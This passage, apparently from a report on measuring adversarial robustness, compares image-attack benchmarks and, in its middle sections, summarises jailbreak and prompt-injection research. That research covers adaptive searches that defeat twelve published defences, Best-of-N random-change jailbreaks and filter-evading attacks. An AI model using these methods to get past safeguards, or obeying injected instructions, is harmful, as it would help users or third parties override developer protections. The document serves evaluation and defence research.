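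For $\ell_\infty$ changes on CIFAR-10, two versions of Auto-PGD scored highest, at 97.6% and 97.5%, while the single-step fast gradient sign method scored 62.9%. No attack reached 100% for any norm, so every attack missed some small changes that another found. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size, and nearly all of them rescaled the gradient so that its length did not determine the step size.

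The software library mattered as much as the choice of attack. The table shows three cases in which two implementations of Auto-PGD had very different optimality scores.

| Dataset and norm | Better implementation | Worse implementation |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_1$ | 90.9% (original code) | 25.6% (ART library) |
| ImageNet, $\ell_2$ | 95.9% (AdvLib library) | 36.2% (original code) |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ | 97.0% (AdvLib library) | 39.1% (original code) |

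In the first case, the ART version ran the attack from five random starts by default and the original from one. Restarts normally make an attack stronger, but here they used up the 2,000 passes before the attack could try smaller perturbation limits. In the other two cases, Cinà and colleagues point out that the original code used the cross-entropy loss and AdvLib used the difference of logits ratio. A paper that names its attack but not the library and settings therefore omits choices that can change the result by more than 50 points.

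The first case also shows a weakness of the comparison. Auto-PGD searches for an error within a fixed limit, whereas AttackBench scores the size of the smallest successful change. To find that change, AttackBench must run Auto-PGD repeatedly with different limits, and all these runs share the 2,000 passes. Attacks designed to find the smallest change don't need these repeated runs.

Optimality summarises results over many perturbation limits but only one budget, so the ranking could differ at 100 passes. The ideal attack is also only the best of those tested. If all of them miss the same small change, an attack can score 100% and still overstate robustness.

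An attack that uses fewer passes can still take longer. In the $\ell_\infty$ test on CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD used an average of 775 forward and 755 backward passes and took 711.5 seconds, while AdvLib's ordinary PGD used 1,000 forward and 990 backward passes and took 281.8 seconds.

### Searching over text

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so attackers have to search over discrete symbols. Attackers also have different goals. In a jailbreak, a user tries to make the model give help that its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page, email or other material that the model will read, to make the model act against its user.

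Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds, which corresponds to one minus accuracy under attack. They often do not define a precise perturbation set, since the attacker may write almost any text, and they need a judge, usually another model, to decide whether a reply counts as a success.

The main ways of searching differ in what they need and what they cost.

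- A gradient-guided attack uses the gradient to suggest which tokens to replace, then runs the model on real replacements to see which ones help.
- A random search, like Square Attack on images, keeps a random change if it improves the attack's score.
- A model-driven search asks a second language model to propose new attempts after it has read the results of earlier ones.
- A reinforcement-learning attack also updates the second model's weights, so that it learns to propose attempts that score well.
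- Human attackers write attempts themselves and can bring in ideas that no program was set up to try.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes all of these attacks as one loop, in which the attacker proposes candidates, scores them, selects the best and updates the search. The computation needed for each iteration varies greatly. The paper cites a standard gradient-guided attack that uses 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) to choose 20 tokens.

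### Counting computation instead of queries

Counting queries treats a query to a small model the same as a query to a large one, and ignores any computation the attacker does elsewhere, such as running a second model to write the attempts. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues, 2024) instead counts the floating-point operations (FLOPs), or individual arithmetic steps, needed to create a jailbreak. This total does not depend on the attacker's hardware.

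They also applied the same restriction to every attack's text, because some attacks produce readable sentences and others produce strings of unrelated tokens, which a simple filter can block. They built a filter that measures how rare each pair of neighbouring tokens is in a collection of about a trillion tokens, set it to accept 99.9% of ordinary text, and adapted five attacks to get past it. The table shows average success rates over ten open models, from families such as Llama and Gemma.

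| Attack | How it searches | No filter | Filter, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | random token changes | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | gradient-guided token changes | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | evolving readable prompts | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | rewriting by a second model | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | sampling likely tokens | 10% | 10% |

The random search had the highest success rate and needed the least computation. Attacks designed to produce readable text did worse than the adapted token-changing attacks, even with a filter that favours readable text. Without the adaptation, the filter would have blocked most of what PRS and GCG produce, and the models would have looked much safer.

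However, PRS also puts the harmful request inside a ready-made template. FLOPs don't include the work of writing that template, so the comparison favours PRS if its success depends heavily on human ingenuity. The models also date from 2023 and 2024, and the attacks may rank differently on newer ones.

Boreiko and colleagues chose a filter that needs little compute, partly because a compute-heavy one could mislead evaluators. If every attempt required running a large language model to check the text, attacks would become slow and researchers might find fewer jailbreaks. The defence would then look robust even though the jailbreaks still existed, because few people would have the compute to test it properly.

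### Twelve defences and a larger budget

Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, using attacks adapted to each one. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Those evaluations typically used a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose search with a small budget.

| Defence | How it works | Attacker | Success rate |
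|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | mark or repeat the trusted instructions | model-driven search | above 95% |
| RPO | adds an optimised protective prompt | reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | trains the model on attacks | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | trains the model on attacks | reinforcement learning | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | trains the model on attacks | model-driven search | 96% |
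| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | filter suspicious text | model-driven search | 90% or more |
| PIGuard | filters suspicious text | model-driven search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | checks whether the model still follows a hidden instruction | reinforcement learning | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | runs the model twice and compares its actions | model-driven search | 95% |

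These figures can't be used to rank the defences, because Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and chose the attack they thought most likely to work. They ran the gradient-guided attack only on RPO, where it reached 96%. They generally advise against using such attacks on language models because the attacks are still unreliable.

The budgets were far smaller than 256,000 queries. The model-driven search could make up to 800 queries per scenario and usually stopped improving after 100 to 200. The reinforcement-learning attack ran 32 sessions of five attempts for each test case and also used computation to update the attacking model.

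Knowledge of the defence could matter as much as the budget. Against MELON, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without any information about the defence and in 95% with a full description of it. MELON runs the model a second time with a harmless task, and with the description, the search soon found text that triggered the harmful action only in the first run.

On GPT-5 Mini, the fixed list of attacks scored 0% both with no added defence and with each of seven defences, so it gave no useful information. The search scored 75% with no added defence and between 47% and 81% with the defences. It did slightly better against Protect AI than against no defence, probably because its results vary a lot from run to run, so small differences between these figures mean little.

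Nasr and colleagues also give the median number of queries before the first success, counting only scenarios in which the search succeeded. For GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the median was 73.5. But the search succeeded in only 47% of all scenarios for this target, so the median over all of them is more than 800. Leaving out the scenarios that used the whole query budget can make a hard target look easy to attack.

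Attack success rates should also be considered alongside the usefulness of the defended system, since a filter that blocked everything would reduce the rate to 0%. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard held the search's success rate to 71%, the lowest of the seven defences, but the share of ordinary tasks that the system completed fell from 74% to 39%.

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, as is usual in security research, and did not try to measure how hard each defence was to break. They argue that a defence is not truly secure if a cluster of graphics processors can overcome it in a day. This is the right standard for a claim about the worst case, since a harmful input exists however hard it is to find. But somebody deciding whether to deploy a system may want to know if an attack takes ten queries or ten million. And if an attack fails, readers can judge how much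 the failure means only if they know how many queries and how much computation the attack was allowed.

### People against automated search

Nasr and colleagues also held a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the same kinds of system for $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios that both the people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them with up to 800 queries. The participants as a group also needed fewer queries.

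This comparison favours the people, because it compares hundreds of them with a single run of the search. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of success, at least one succeeds with probability $1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99\%$. Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would help the search significantly. A fairer comparison is with the three people who attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

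Even this comparison does not match the attackers on effort. The participants chose how much effort to put into each scenario, and there is no obvious way to convert an hour of a skilled person's time into a number of queries. A person may think for ten minutes before making one attempt, while a program can make hundreds of attempts in that time.

The competition's success rates per submission are even harder to interpret. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% succeeded with it. A filter that blocks suspicious text should not make attacks easier, so the difference probably comes from who took part and how often they resubmitted attacks that had already worked.

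### Success at several numbers of attempts

The simplest attack on a language model is to keep trying. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) made small random changes that left a harmful request understandable, and sent the altered versions to the model until one worked or they had sent $N$ of them. This is a worst-of-$k$ adversary for text. They used 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard benchmark. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of the time, one unaltered attempt succeeded on 0.6% of the requests. With random changes, the success rate was 41% after 100 attempts and 78% after 10,000. Against GPT-4o, 100 attempts per request cost $9 in total and succeeded on half of the requests.

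Allowing more attempts can also change which of two attacks succeeds more often. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared random changes with ADV-LLM on GPT-4.1-mini. ADV-LLM succeeded more often on the first attempt, but random changes were ahead by the fifteenth.

Developers usually publish a safety report, or system card, with a new model. A success rate for one attempt says little about an attacker who can make a thousand, so these reports would be more informative if they gave the rate at several numbers of attempts, such as 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. Evaluators don't need a separate experiment for each. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives an exact calculation from stored attempts. If $s$ of $M$ stored attempts on a request succeeded, the probability that a random selection of $N$ of them includes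 a success is

$$1 - \binom{M-s}{N} \Big/ \binom{M}{N}$$

If $s = 4$ of $M = 100$ attempts succeed, a random sample of 10 attempts includes at least one success with probability 0.35. When the attempts are run in random order, the first success comes on average at attempt $(M+1)/(s+1)$, or about the twentieth.

The calculation always describes the stored attempts, but it predicts an attacker's success only if the attempts differ. If a model always gives the same reply to the same text, attempts after the first add nothing. *Depth, Not Breadth* therefore recommends reporting the number of distinct replies per request divided by the number of attempts, which was between 0.97 and 1.00 in its main experiments.

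Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to mistake a harmless reply for a harmful one. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, an attack with 1,000 attempts will appear to succeed on 63% of requests even if the model never gives a harmful reply. Hughes and colleagues therefore reviewed every apparent success by hand. The reliability of a reported jailbreak, unlike that of an image classifier's error, depends on the judge's accuracy.

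*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of noise on Jev, a model that returns decisions such as yes or no instead of text. Resending an unchanged request changed only 0.17% of decisions. On a sample of 465 cases, a single proposed edit turned 13.1% of correct decisions into wrong ones, and an adaptive search raised this to 43.2%. For a search that makes 96 queries and keeps the worst result, a control with the same number of queries would be 96 unchanged requests, unless the evaluator retests the final edit with fresh queries.

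Hu and colleagues also state the query limit for each of their twelve methods, which ranges from 64 to 1,024. Inserting a flawed argument changed 77.2% of decisions with a limit of 96 queries, while replacing words with synonyms changed at most 9.1% with a limit of 256. The query limits can't explain this difference, because the weaker method had the higher limit.

### Where the power law comes from

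Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula fitted the success rate of many models as the number of attempts grew:

$$-\log(\text{success rate}) \approx a N^{-b}$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ between models. When the success rate is close to 1, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of requests on which the attack still fails, so this share falls as a power of $N$.

This is surprising because, if each attempt on a request succeeds with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ fail shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed the exponential pattern for individual requests and explained the power law in the average by how $p$ varies between requests.

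After $N$ attempts, the requests still unbroken are mostly those whose success probability per attempt, $p$, is below about $1/N$. If the share of requests with $p$ below $x$ is $\sqrt{x}$, then 10% of requests have $p$ below 1/100, and 1% have $p$ below 1/10,000. Making the unbroken share ten times smaller therefore takes about 100 times as many attempts.

More generally, suppose the density of requests near $p = 0$ is $C p^{b-1}$, where $C$ and $b$ are constants. For small $p$, the probability that all $N$ attempts fail is close to $e^{-Np}$, and averaging this over the requests gives

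$$\int_0^\infty C p^{b-1} e^{-Np}\, dp = C\,\Gamma(b)\, N^{-b}$$

Here $\Gamma(b)$ is the gamma function, a constant once $b$ is fixed. Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse, that under mild conditions a power law in the average requires this kind of density near zero. One model, Llama 3 8B, had no such group of very resistant requests. Repeated attempts succeeded on every request within the budget, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

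### The risk in extrapolating

A power law lets an evaluator predict the effect of a large budget from a small experiment. Hughes and colleagues fitted theirs to 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate after 10,000 on text, or 7,200 on images and audio. The average error was 4.6 percentage points, but the forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates.

Feng and colleagues forecast from 100 attempts instead. They assume that $p$ follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and estimate from the data a parameter $\alpha$ that describes its shape near zero. The share of requests still unbroken after $N$ attempts then follows from the share unbroken after $n$:

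$$\text{unbroken}(N) \approx \text{unbroken}(n) \times \left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

If 40% of requests survive 100 attempts and $\alpha = 0.3$, about 20% should survive 1,000. In their tests, forecasts for 1,000 attempts were off by 1.66 points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They warn that the fitted values describe one combination of attack, model, judge and set of requests, and may not hold for another.

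Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In his model, the logarithm of $p$ roughly follows a bell curve, so very small values of $p$ are rarer than a power law requires, and the exponent keeps growing with $N$. His fitted values for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, give an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 attempts and 1.5 at 10,000. Under his formula, 37% of requests survive 100 attempts and about 0.4% survive 10,000. Extrapolating from 100 attempts with a constant exponent would predict that 3.7% survive 10,000, about nine times too many.

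Biroli reports that his statistical model, fitted to at most 100 attempts, predicts results at 10,000 attempts. It would also explain why Hughes and colleagues' forecasts were too low for the most vulnerable models. But he tested only open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, and in most of his experiments he added noise to the language model's internal representation of the text, which an outside attacker can't do to a closed model.

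The forecasts could also be too high. A beta distribution and a bell curve for $\log p$ both assume that every request has some chance of success, however small, so both predict that the attack will eventually break everything. If the model would never comply with some requests, whatever random changes the attacker made, the success rate would level off below 100%. An experiment can't rule this out. After 10,000 failed attempts on a request, $p$ could still be anywhere from zero to 0.0003 at 95% confidence. If $p = 0$, the request would survive a million attempts, but if $p = 0.0003$, it would almost certainly break within the first 20,000.

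## Comparing adversary strength across threat models

The grid attack by Engstrom and colleagues left a standard ResNet-50 with 31% accuracy on rotated and shifted ImageNet pictures. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019) measured 0.0% accuracy for another standard ResNet-50 when PGD could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. (This result comes from a later, rewritten version of the paper.) Both networks classify about 76% of unaltered pictures correctly, but the gap between 31% and 0.0% does not by itself show that pixel changes are the stronger threat.

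The conclusion depends on what "stronger" means. It also requires that both attacks come close to the worst case in their own perturbation sets, that the two sets be of comparable size, and that the alterations not change the pictures' correct labels.

### Three meanings of strength

Accuracy under attack depends on the strength of the search method, the perturbation set and the attacker. A stronger search method finds a larger share of the errors in a given perturbation set, while a stronger perturbation set contains errors for more images. A stronger attacker has more access to the model or a larger budget, and can therefore run searches that weaker attackers can't.

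Kaufmann and colleagues report results in which one of these changes and the other two stay roughly fixed.

| What changes | Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Set: pixel limit of 2/255, 4/255 or 8/255 | pixel-trained ResNet-50 | 43.6%, 33.8%, 18.4% |
| Search: random values, then gradient steps | standard ResNet-50 | 55.2%, 1.6% |
| Access: attack images made on another network, then on the model itself | small vision transformer | 60.0%, 6.5% |

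The first row uses two of the Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack. The other rows average the model's accuracy over eight perturbation sets that are not limits on pixel changes. In each set, a function $A$ turns the picture $x$ and a list of parameters $\delta$ into an altered picture, and the limit applies to the parameters:

$$S(x) = \{A(x, \delta) : \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon\}$$

The parameters of the Elastic attack set how far each pixel moves, which warps the image. In the Snow attack, they set the brightness of individual snowflakes. Of the other six attacks, three add wood-grain patterns, coloured polygons or striped noise, and three imitate pixelation, JPEG compression or a faulty display.

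Kaufmann and colleagues searched these sets by running PGD on $\delta$, and compared it with a randomised grid search that used 1,000 forward passes per picture. Accuracy was 74.1% under grid search and 7.2% under PGD, so PGD was the stronger attack, the reverse of the result for rotations and shifts. This fits the earlier explanation based on the number of parameters, because warping a picture 224 pixels wide involves about 100,000 parameters, compared with three for rotations and shifts. Whether grid search is stronger or weaker than gradient search therefore depends on the perturbation set.

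The choice of search also reversed the ranking of two models. With random parameter values, the standard ResNet-50 had 55.2% accuracy and one trained against pixel changes of 8/255 had 40.6%. After the gradient steps, the standard network had 1.6% and the pixel-trained one had 10.0%.

### A weak search in one of the sets

A weak search can distort a comparison of two perturbation sets, just as it can reverse a ranking of two models. If the search is much weaker in set A than in set B, set A can look less dangerous even when it contains more errors.

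To establish which set is more dangerous, only the attack that leaves the higher accuracy has to be close to the worst case. The pixel attack in the opening example already leaves 0.0% accuracy, so the pixel set leaves at most as much accuracy as the rotation set. However, the 31% for rotations comes from a coarse grid with shifts 12 pixels apart, and a finer search could lower it. The gap is therefore unknown, and ruling out a gap of zero would require certificates for some of the rotated pictures.

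DINOv2, the vision model mentioned earlier, shows how a weak search can make a model look robust. Kaufmann and colleagues found that Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to 0.0% with pixel changes of up to 4/255, while PGD with the same limit reduced it only to 15.3%. Accuracy under Snow was 14.2%, so with PGD alone, the two sets of changes would have looked about equally dangerous to this model.

Accuracy under PGD fell only from 16.7% to 14.4% as the pixel limit grew from 2/255 to 8/255, which suggests that PGD was missing more damaging perturbations. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, DINOv2 had 37.7% accuracy under PGD at 8/255 and 0.0% under Auto-PGD. A pixel-trained ResNet-50 had 15.7% under PGD and 13.6% under Auto-PGD.

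A stronger attack may also push DINOv2's accuracy under Snow below 14.2%, because that figure comes from ordinary PGD. The model's average of 27.7% over the eight sets, the best on the benchmark, comes from ordinary PGD too. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that future work also compare models under AutoAttack.

### Sets measured in different units

The second premise is that the sets are of comparable size, but degrees of rotation and changes in pixel value have no common unit. Counting the pictures in each set doesn't help, since a set can contain very many nearly identical, harmless pictures. The comparison is straightforward only when one set contains the other, as the 8/255 set contains the 4/255 set.

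The choice of limits can decide which adversary appears stronger. The standard ResNet-50 has 76% accuracy with no pixel changes and 0.0% with changes of up to 4/255. At some limit in between, pixel changes should reduce accuracy about as much as the rotations and shifts do. An evaluator could treat that limit as equivalent to the rotations and shifts, but only for this network. The pixel-trained ResNet-50 still has 33.8% accuracy at 4/255, so its equivalent limit is probably quite different.

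Testing at a single size can also mislead. An earlier version of the same paper, by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), plots the accuracy of a network trained against $\ell_2$ pixel changes. The network seems to resist small warps, but larger warps show that the resistance does not carry over. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019), a summary of that work, reports that testing too narrow a range of sizes can reverse conclusions about robustness.

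### Correct labels that change inside the set

The third premise is that every altered picture keeps its correct label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that about 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer fit their original labels at the usual limit of 8/255. The estimate comes from a small study in which they showed people the pictures that had fooled a network they had trained. That network kept 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, a record at the time.

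If all of these pictures are among the 26% on which the network failed, they make up nearly two fifths of its recorded errors. The network's output may have been reasonable for some of these pictures as altered.

Suppose that, for a share $q$ of the test images, the perturbation set contains a picture with a different correct label. A classifier that labels every picture correctly will then disagree with the original label somewhere in each of those sets, so its measured worst-case accuracy is at most $1 - q$, or 90% if $q$ is 10%.

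A classifier that scores 95% on such a test must be giving its old answer to some pictures that now show something else. This mistake, called excessive invariance, is the opposite of the excessive sensitivity that adversarial examples normally reveal, where the answer changes but the correct label does not. Training a model to keep its answer throughout a set that contains label changes trains it to make this mistake.

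The 10% estimate of $q$ may be too low. AutoAttack searches for pictures that fool the network and returns one per image. A search for pictures that change people's answers might find more such pictures.

Whether an adversarial image still fits its original label also depends on the network under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues cite earlier research in which adversarial images fooled people more easily if they were made by attacking a robust network. OpenAI notes that an attack with a large perturbation limit uses the full limit only against strong defences. Label changes therefore probably matter little for the standard ResNet-50 at 4/255, but they could distort a comparison between robust networks.

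Kaufmann and colleagues checked the labels for their own eight sets by having four people classify each picture and taking the majority answer. People were right on 95.4% of unaltered pictures and, on average, 91.2% of attacked ones. Their accuracy was unusually low under Glitch, which imitates a faulty display. They classified 80.2% of Glitch pictures correctly, compared with 93.4% under Gabor, which adds striped noise, and marked 16% of the Glitch pictures as corrupted or ambiguous. A model that scores 10 points lower on Glitch than on Gabor may therefore have no particular weakness to Glitch.

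### Calibrating by adversarial training

Kang and colleagues put different sets on a common scale by asking how well a network can do when its developers train it against the attack in question. For an attack $A$ of size $\varepsilon$, the adversarial training accuracy $\text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon)$ is the best accuracy that any of their networks reached after adversarial training against $A$. The Unforeseen Attack Robustness (UAR) of a model $M$ compares its accuracy with this reference over six sizes:

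$$\text{UAR}(A, M) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

A score near 100 means that the model does about as well as one trained against the attack.

To choose the six sizes, Kang and colleagues first set a range. The range starts at the largest size at which a network trained against the attack is still almost as accurate as a standard network on unaltered pictures. It ends at the first size at which the trained network's accuracy falls below 25% or the altered pictures confuse people. They then double the size repeatedly from the start of the range to the end, and keep the six sizes whose reference accuracies best match those for $\ell_\infty$ pixel changes. For Gabor, they kept six sizes out of ten.

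*advex-uar*, the code release by Kang, Sun and colleagues, lists the reference accuracies, so others can calculate a UAR without training any networks. The table shows one calculation for Elastic on ImageNet-100, and its second row is invented.

| | Size 1 | Size 2 | Size 3 | Size 4 | Size 5 | Size 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference accuracy | 85.9 | 83.2 | 78.1 | 75.6 | 57.0 | 22.5 | 402.3 |
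| Model being tested | 80 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 10 | 0 | 240 |

The model's UAR is $100 \times 240 / 402.3 \approx 60$. The same six accuracies would give a UAR of 67 against the JPEG attack, whose reference accuracies add up to 356.2, and 53 against Fog, where they add up to 449.6. The UAR is lower against Fog because training against Fog works better.

The published scores show why a scale covering several attacks is useful. The table below gives results for networks trained against $\ell_\infty$ pixel changes, with limits on the 0–255 scale. The last column is the average UAR over six attacks not used in training: $\ell_1$ pixel changes (a limit on the sum of the changes), Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor.

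| Training limit | Accuracy, unaltered | UAR, $\ell_\infty$ pixel changes | Average UAR, six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

A developer who tested only against $\ell_\infty$ changes would choose a training limit of 16, but the average over the other attacks is highest at a limit of 4 and falls considerably by 16. Training against $\ell_2$ changes gave better averages on these attacks, up to 50.7.

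The main objection to UAR is that its reference depends on current training methods. If researchers found a better way to train against Fog and updated the reference, every other model's UAR against Fog would fall, although neither the models nor the set had changed. UAR measures how far a model falls short of a specialist rather than which set is more dangerous.

Adding up accuracies also gives the small sizes most of the weight. A model that matched the reference at the three smallest $\ell_\infty$ sizes and got everything wrong at the other three would still score 67. The calibration can match the sizes only approximately: at the largest size, the reference accuracy is 12.9% for $\ell_\infty$ changes and 64.7% for Fog, presumably because thicker fog would confuse people.

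Finally, any weakness in the search affects UAR. If an attack found no additional errors, the model and the reference would both keep their ordinary accuracy, and the model would score close to 100.

### Calibrating by what people notice

Another way to compare sets is by how visible their changes are. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, estimate this with LPIPS, a distance between two pictures based on how differently a neural network responds to them. Let $\hat g_{l,i}(x)$ be the list of activations in layer $l$ at position $i$, rescaled to length 1, and let $w_l$ and $h_l$ be the layer's width and height. Then

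$$d(x, x')^2 = \sum_l \frac{1}{w_l h_l} \sum_i \big\|\hat g_{l,i}(x) - \hat g_{l,i}(x')\big\|_2^2$$

The inner sum adds the differences over all positions in a layer. Dividing by $w_l h_l$ turns it into an average, so that layers with many positions don't dominate. The perturbation set contains every picture within distance $\varepsilon$ of the original, whether the attacker recolours it, warps it or changes individual pixels.

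Laidlaw and colleagues asked people how noticeable they found seven types of adversarial change, each at several sizes. LPIPS agreed well with their judgements across all seven types. An evaluator can use such results to set limits for different attacks that make their changes about equally noticeable.

Their attack on this set tries to increase the margin of a wrong class over the correct one, minus a penalty if the image exceeds the distance limit. It cut the accuracy of the most robust classifier they tested on ImageNet-100 to 2.4%. They call it by far the strongest attack at a given level of visibility. Some of this strength comes from the set, which allows any kind of change within the limit, while a recolouring attack can only change colours.

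LPIPS depends on the network that computes it. In one version of the test, Laidlaw and colleagues compute the distance with the classifier under attack. Two classifiers tested this way face different perturbation sets, so their accuracies are hard to compare. Using the same separate network for every classifier avoids this, but that network can also be fooled, and an attacker may find pictures that have a small LPIPS distance but look different to people.

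The set is also harder to search than a pixel set. Even finding the best direction for a small step requires approximation, as does moving a picture back inside the limit. High accuracy may therefore reflect a weak search.

A more basic objection is that an obvious change to a picture can leave its correct label unchanged. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a sticker-like patch, and a photograph of a dog rotated by 30 degrees is another. If the concern is whether a model recognises objects that people still recognise, a scale of visibility excludes many of the relevant pictures.

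### Calibrating by human mistakes

Measuring human accuracy on the altered pictures addresses that objection. An evaluator could choose limits at which people make the same number of mistakes in each set, or keep the limits and compare the model with people on the same pictures. On CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues' best network is 26 points below perfect accuracy, but only about 16 points below their estimate of human accuracy.

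For their other main result, they trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of generated data and extrapolated the trend. They forecast that accuracy under attack will also level off near 90%, and that reaching human performance with current methods would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 top graphics processors of the time. The match between the two 90% figures is suggestive, but one is a long extrapolation and the other comes from a small group of people.

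People and models also face different tests in this comparison. The attack adapts to the model by following its gradients, and people then see the resulting pictures. The human figure is not a worst-case accuracy, because nobody searched the set for the pictures most likely to fool people. It also depends on the network used to make the pictures, the time people have and the answers they can choose from. Repeating such a study for every new set and model would be expensive.

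### Average and worst scores over many attacks

Instead of converting one set into the units of another, an evaluator can test a model on many sets and combine the results. The later version of the benchmark does this with the plain average of accuracy over its eight attacks, at one fixed size each. Three possible summaries of $n$ attacks are

$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j, \qquad \text{worst attack} = \min_j a_j, \qquad \text{union} = \text{share of images that survive all } n$$

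The union score is the combined accuracy from the start of this report, applied to attacks with different perturbation sets. It can't exceed the worst-attack score, which can't exceed the average.

The table gives the first two summaries for four of the ImageNet models that Kaufmann and colleagues tested.

| Model | Average of eight attacks | Worst of the eight | Pixel changes of 4/255, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
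| ViT-base, pixel-trained | 25.8% | 8.1% (coloured polygons) | 57.1% |
| ConvNeXt-base, pixel-trained | 22.3% | 2.5% (coloured polygons) | 58.0% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | 19.2% | 0.0% (JPEG) | 0.0% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$-trained | 13.9% | 0.3% (coloured polygons) | 34.1% |

ConvNeXt-V2-large is much more robust than the $\ell_2$-trained ResNet-50 on average, but an attacker who could choose the attack would make it misclassify every image. Average robustness is the appropriate summary if the attacker cannot choose the attack, and worst-case robustness is appropriate if they can.

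The average also depends on which attacks are included. Adding a ninth attack that left ViT-base with 90% accuracy would raise its average from 25.8% to 32.9% without any change to the model. Adding an attack can't raise the worst-attack or union score. However, a single attack that is too large or changes the correct labels can distort these scores, and a low score doesn't show whether the model is also vulnerable to the other attack sets.

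Laidlaw and colleagues report union scores on ImageNet-100 for five attacks: $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ pixel changes, JPEG, warping and recolouring. A network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes scored 0.5%, one trained against $\ell_2$ changes scored 12.3%, and one trained against their perceptual set scored 32.5%. The last network had not trained directly against any of the five attacks, but robustness to all five does not imply robustness to a sixth.

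### Using two kinds of change at once

An attacker who can apply only one of two kinds of change to each picture is weaker than one who can apply both. Suppose rotations alone lower accuracy by 20 points and pixel changes alone lower it by 30. If the attacker must choose one for each picture, accuracy falls by between 30 and 50 points. It falls by 30 if pixel changes break every picture that rotations break, and by 50 if no picture is vulnerable to both. If the attacker can rotate a picture and then change its pixels, accuracy can fall by more than 50 points, because some pictures may fail only under the combination.

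Engstrom and colleagues combined PGD on pixel values with random or grid-searched rotations and shifts. The drops in accuracy from the two attacks were roughly additive. They take this as evidence that robustness to pixel changes and robustness to rotations and shifts are largely independent.

Additive accuracy losses do not by themselves show that pixel changes fool different pictures from rotations and shifts. The losses could add up even if both fooled many of the same pictures, provided the combination fooled others that neither could fool alone. The losses also cannot keep adding up once little accuracy remains. Rotations and shifts alone leave the standard CIFAR-10 network with 2.80% accuracy, so pixel changes can remove at most another 2.80 points.

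The effects of rotations and shifts are not always additive either. On MNIST, the joint grid caused far more errors than the separate grids put together. Testing rotations and shifts separately therefore can't replace testing them together.

### When training for one set affects another

Developers could train a model against several perturbation sets at once. Laidlaw and colleagues cite papers that take this approach, including one from 2019 by Florian Tramèr and Dan Boneh. They note that it generally makes the model less robust to each set than training against that set alone would.

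Kang and colleagues trained a network against $\ell_1$ pixel changes, and it had a UAR of 87 against those changes and 59 against $\ell_\infty$ changes. A second network, trained against both with the same $\ell_1$ limit, scored 62 and 44, so it did worse even against the $\ell_\infty$ changes added to its training. Joint training against $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_2$ changes did not cause this harm, but it took twice the computation and raised the average UAR over the six other attacks only from 50.7 to 50.9.

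The method of joint training matters too. Kaufmann and colleagues tested a method that learns what noise to add during training so that the network resists changes from several $\ell_p$ sets. On CIFAR-10, a network trained this way averaged 51.1% accuracy on attacks not used in its training, compared with 39.8% for a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ changes alone.

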